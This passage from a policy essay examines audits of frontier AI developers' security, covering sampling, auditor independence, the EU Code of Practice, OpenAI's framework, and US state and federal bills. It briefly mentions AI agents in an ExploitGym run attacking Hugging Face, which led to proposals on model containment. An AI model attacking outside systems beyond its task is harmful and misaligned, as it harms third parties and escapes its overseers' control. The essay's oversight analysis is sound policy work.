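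A developer could employ all its internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do the work, or combine the two under a permanent chief audit executive. The combination suits security well because employees could read the complete access logs, while outside specialists in cloud systems or physical break-ins would see only what they needed.

Such a team might have helped with OpenAI's June 2026 alert. Before the agents attacked Hugging Face, an internal auditor who reviewed serious alerts every week could have told the board about the decision to let the ExploitGym run continue, provided the auditor knew enough to see why the alert mattered.

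Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance alone. But outside auditors can build on internal auditors' work by repeating some of it. If an internal team tested 300 access requests and an outside auditor repeated 25 of those tests, chosen at random, and got the same results, the outside auditor could say with 95% confidence that the team was wrong in fewer than about 11% of cases. The outside auditor would still have to check that the original list of requests was complete.

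### Objections to compulsory audits

Cost is a fair objection for a small developer but not for a leading one, which may spend a hundred times the price of an AAL-2 audit on training a single model. The cost estimates may be too low for security audits, though. RAND's SL3 attacker has up to $1 million to spend, so a red team with the same budget could use up all the money estimated for an AAL-2 audit.

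The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would let them work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who owns no such shares, and would train academics to join audit teams. They also propose accreditation with separate qualifications for specialities such as information security. Security is further along, because companies can already choose from many penetration testers. The lead auditor would have to see the testers' results, or the security specialists and the AI specialists could each leave a threat such as poisoned training data to the other.

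Auditors may also refuse the riskiest clients, because a small audit firm could face a ruinous lawsuit if an honest finding lowered a developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, with limits so that someone remains liable when an audit is negligent. If a law requires audits before there are enough good auditors, companies may buy poor audits like those described in the Delve allegations.

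Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, with some justification, since attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026. To reduce this risk, auditors can use monitored laptops, and a team can divide the most sensitive material among its members. Software called PySyft lets auditors test a model while each side keeps its information private, but Anthropic and AISI have tried it only on small systems outside normal operation. A security auditor rarely needs the weights. The list of weaknesses the auditor finds is a more dangerous secret, and software cannot hide it from the auditor, who has to know it to do the audit.

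In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers, with equal fees from each, would need seven clients to stay below 15% and 11 to stay below 10%. There may not be enough leading developers for even one such firm. An audit firm could also take clients that aren't frontier developers, or a common fund could pay for the audits. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the audited company at AAL-3. They wanted progress on such arrangements by the end of 2026.

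The last objection is that no detailed, widely recognised criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues accept this and suggest that auditors begin with each company's own claims. This would reward vague promises. When Anthropic narrowed its commitment on insiders in May 2025, it also made any later audit against that commitment easier to pass. But if auditors use a fixed checklist instead, companies may do what is on the list and neglect everything else.

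Security auditors at least have RAND's lists and the Cloud Security Alliance's tests to start from. In the longer term, Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB to set general goals, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. They want governments to approve its standards and give it the power to punish auditors, which would take legislation.

### The EU Code of Practice

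The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattacks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with this and other duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU's AI Office published the final version on July 10, 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025).

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies may reject the Code but must then show that they comply in another way.

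Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company that signs the Code sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. It must obtain assurance that its measures meet this goal. The table quotes the four most relevant requirements in the Code.

| Objective | Measure | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| "independent external validation of security mitigation effectiveness if internal expertise is inadequate" | "regular independent external security reviews as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" | Whether its own experts are good enough to make outsiders unnecessary |
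| "validation of network and physical access management and security gap identification" | "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" | How often to test, and whether to use its own staff |
| "validation of network software integrity" | "competitive bug bounty programs", covering "public-facing endpoints" | How much to pay, and for which flaws |
| "validation of insider threat security mitigations" | "periodic personnel integrity testing" | Who tests the staff, and when |

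The condition in the first row matters most. The largest developers hold the weights that thieves most want, but they could argue that they never need an outside review because they employ many security experts. A bug bounty does not replace an outside review, because an outsider looking for flaws in public-facing systems should not be able to reach the main weight storage.

The Code is stricter about the weights themselves. For unreleased models, it calls for a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, which would give an auditor the complete list that an approval log can't provide. It also calls for restricted access to data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices, which could help guard against the technician at a cloud partner. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change.

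The Security Goal must cover insiders too, though the company decides how capable an insider to plan for. A developer that excluded every employee with access to the weights from the threats it planned for, as Anthropic did in 2025, might have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

A company sends the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report describes the Security Goal and the measures for meeting it, and compares them with guidance such as RAND's study of weight security. The company must attach any available outside security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. It may redact its own report only where national security law requires it to. It must usually send an update on its most capable models at least every six months.

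The public has no right to see this full report, so much depends on how well the AI Office can assess it. The experts who led the drafting expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but still thought the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to change its recruitment and pay to attract better technical staff.

### How OpenAI answers the Code

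OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public response to the Code and California's law. OpenAI lists red-teaming, penetration tests, SOC 2 Type 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification as ways of validating its security, and says it uses internal and external assessors. It does not say who attacked which systems, how often, or whether anyone reached the weights.

The SOC 2 and ISO examinations are the most clearly independent items on the list, but their public scope covers mainly business products. The framework also requires more than one person to approve access to model weights, but a reader cannot tell whether an outside auditor has tested this requirement.

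For reports from the public, OpenAI's framework mentions "vulnerability disclosure programs", which need not pay anyone, whereas the Code calls for competitive bug bounties. OpenAI has run a paid bug bounty since 2023, so the company does more than its framework mentions. The framework lists screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity as protections against insiders, but no integrity tests of staff.

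In the security chapter of its framework, OpenAI does not name the attackers it intends to stop. It may name them in its confidential reports to the AI Office, where the Code requires these details. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and presents important changes to two boards, one in the United States and one in Ireland. It promises to fix any breach of the Code that it finds, but does not promise to have an outsider look for breaches.

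### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors, though the law doesn't require developers to hire any. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about following the framework.

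If a developer writes in its framework that two people approve every request for the weights, and then switches off the second approval for a weekend, it may have broken the law. Without an audit, the state would probably find out only from an employee or after an incident. The state might not learn of a theft either, because SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended in its Advanced AI Framework that governments require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days.

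New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but does not require them to hire an auditor. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed the other two states but added an audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires an independent third party to audit frontier developers' safety practices every year, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

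An annual audit gives a developer a reason to keep records, and an auditor who returns each year can ask what happened to last year's findings. How much the audit reveals about security will depend on the evidence the auditor gets. If auditors only compare a developer's framework with its written policies, they could miss the weekend in March as easily as an AAL-1 auditor could. If they sample access records from the whole year, the audit could resemble AAL-2.

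### The federal bills

Congress has not yet passed a comparable national law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, including independent audits and incident reports, that grow with the size of the developer. OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

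Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on October 16. Both drafts would override the California, New York and Illinois laws that specifically govern frontier AI, so the federal audit would replace the one in Illinois. The drafts differ most on who may carry out the federal audit.

| Law or proposal | Status | Outside examiner |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required |
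| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | An independent third party, every year |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House of Representatives | Evaluators subject to standards and licensing |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the fee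 did not depend on the result. An evaluator could still be lenient to win next year's contract.

Starting without licences has some merit, because few organisations can do this work yet and a licensing office might admit only those whose methods it already understands. But an open market needs some other way to expose bad auditors. Anthropic suggested in its June framework that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and said governments should also explore licensing. It said Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and the October draft fell well short of that.

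Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. To block a model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of very serious harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

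An order to stop selling a model does little about poor security, whatever its merits for dangerous models. It has no effect on a thief who already holds a copy, and a developer with badly protected weights may pose no imminent danger until the theft happens. A duty to repair weaknesses, with fines for delay, would fit the problem better.

Hashim nevertheless considers the draft's provisions on company security better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's June framework indicates what such provisions might involve. Developers would have to test their defences regularly, including against insiders, tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them, and give the agency detailed documents on request. Outside evaluators with privileged access to models would also need strong security, a need that Anthropic's trouble with Irregular soon confirmed.

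The framework does not require an outsider to carry out those security tests, though. Independent evaluators would assess the risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They could ask about safeguards and would receive the unredacted risk report, but they would have no stated right to sample access logs. They could publish their review, including criticism of the company, as long as they kept the company's secrets. A developer could satisfy the evaluation rules without anyone outside the company testing who can access the model weights.

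After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's language on state laws. The FRONTIER Act may change too. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.
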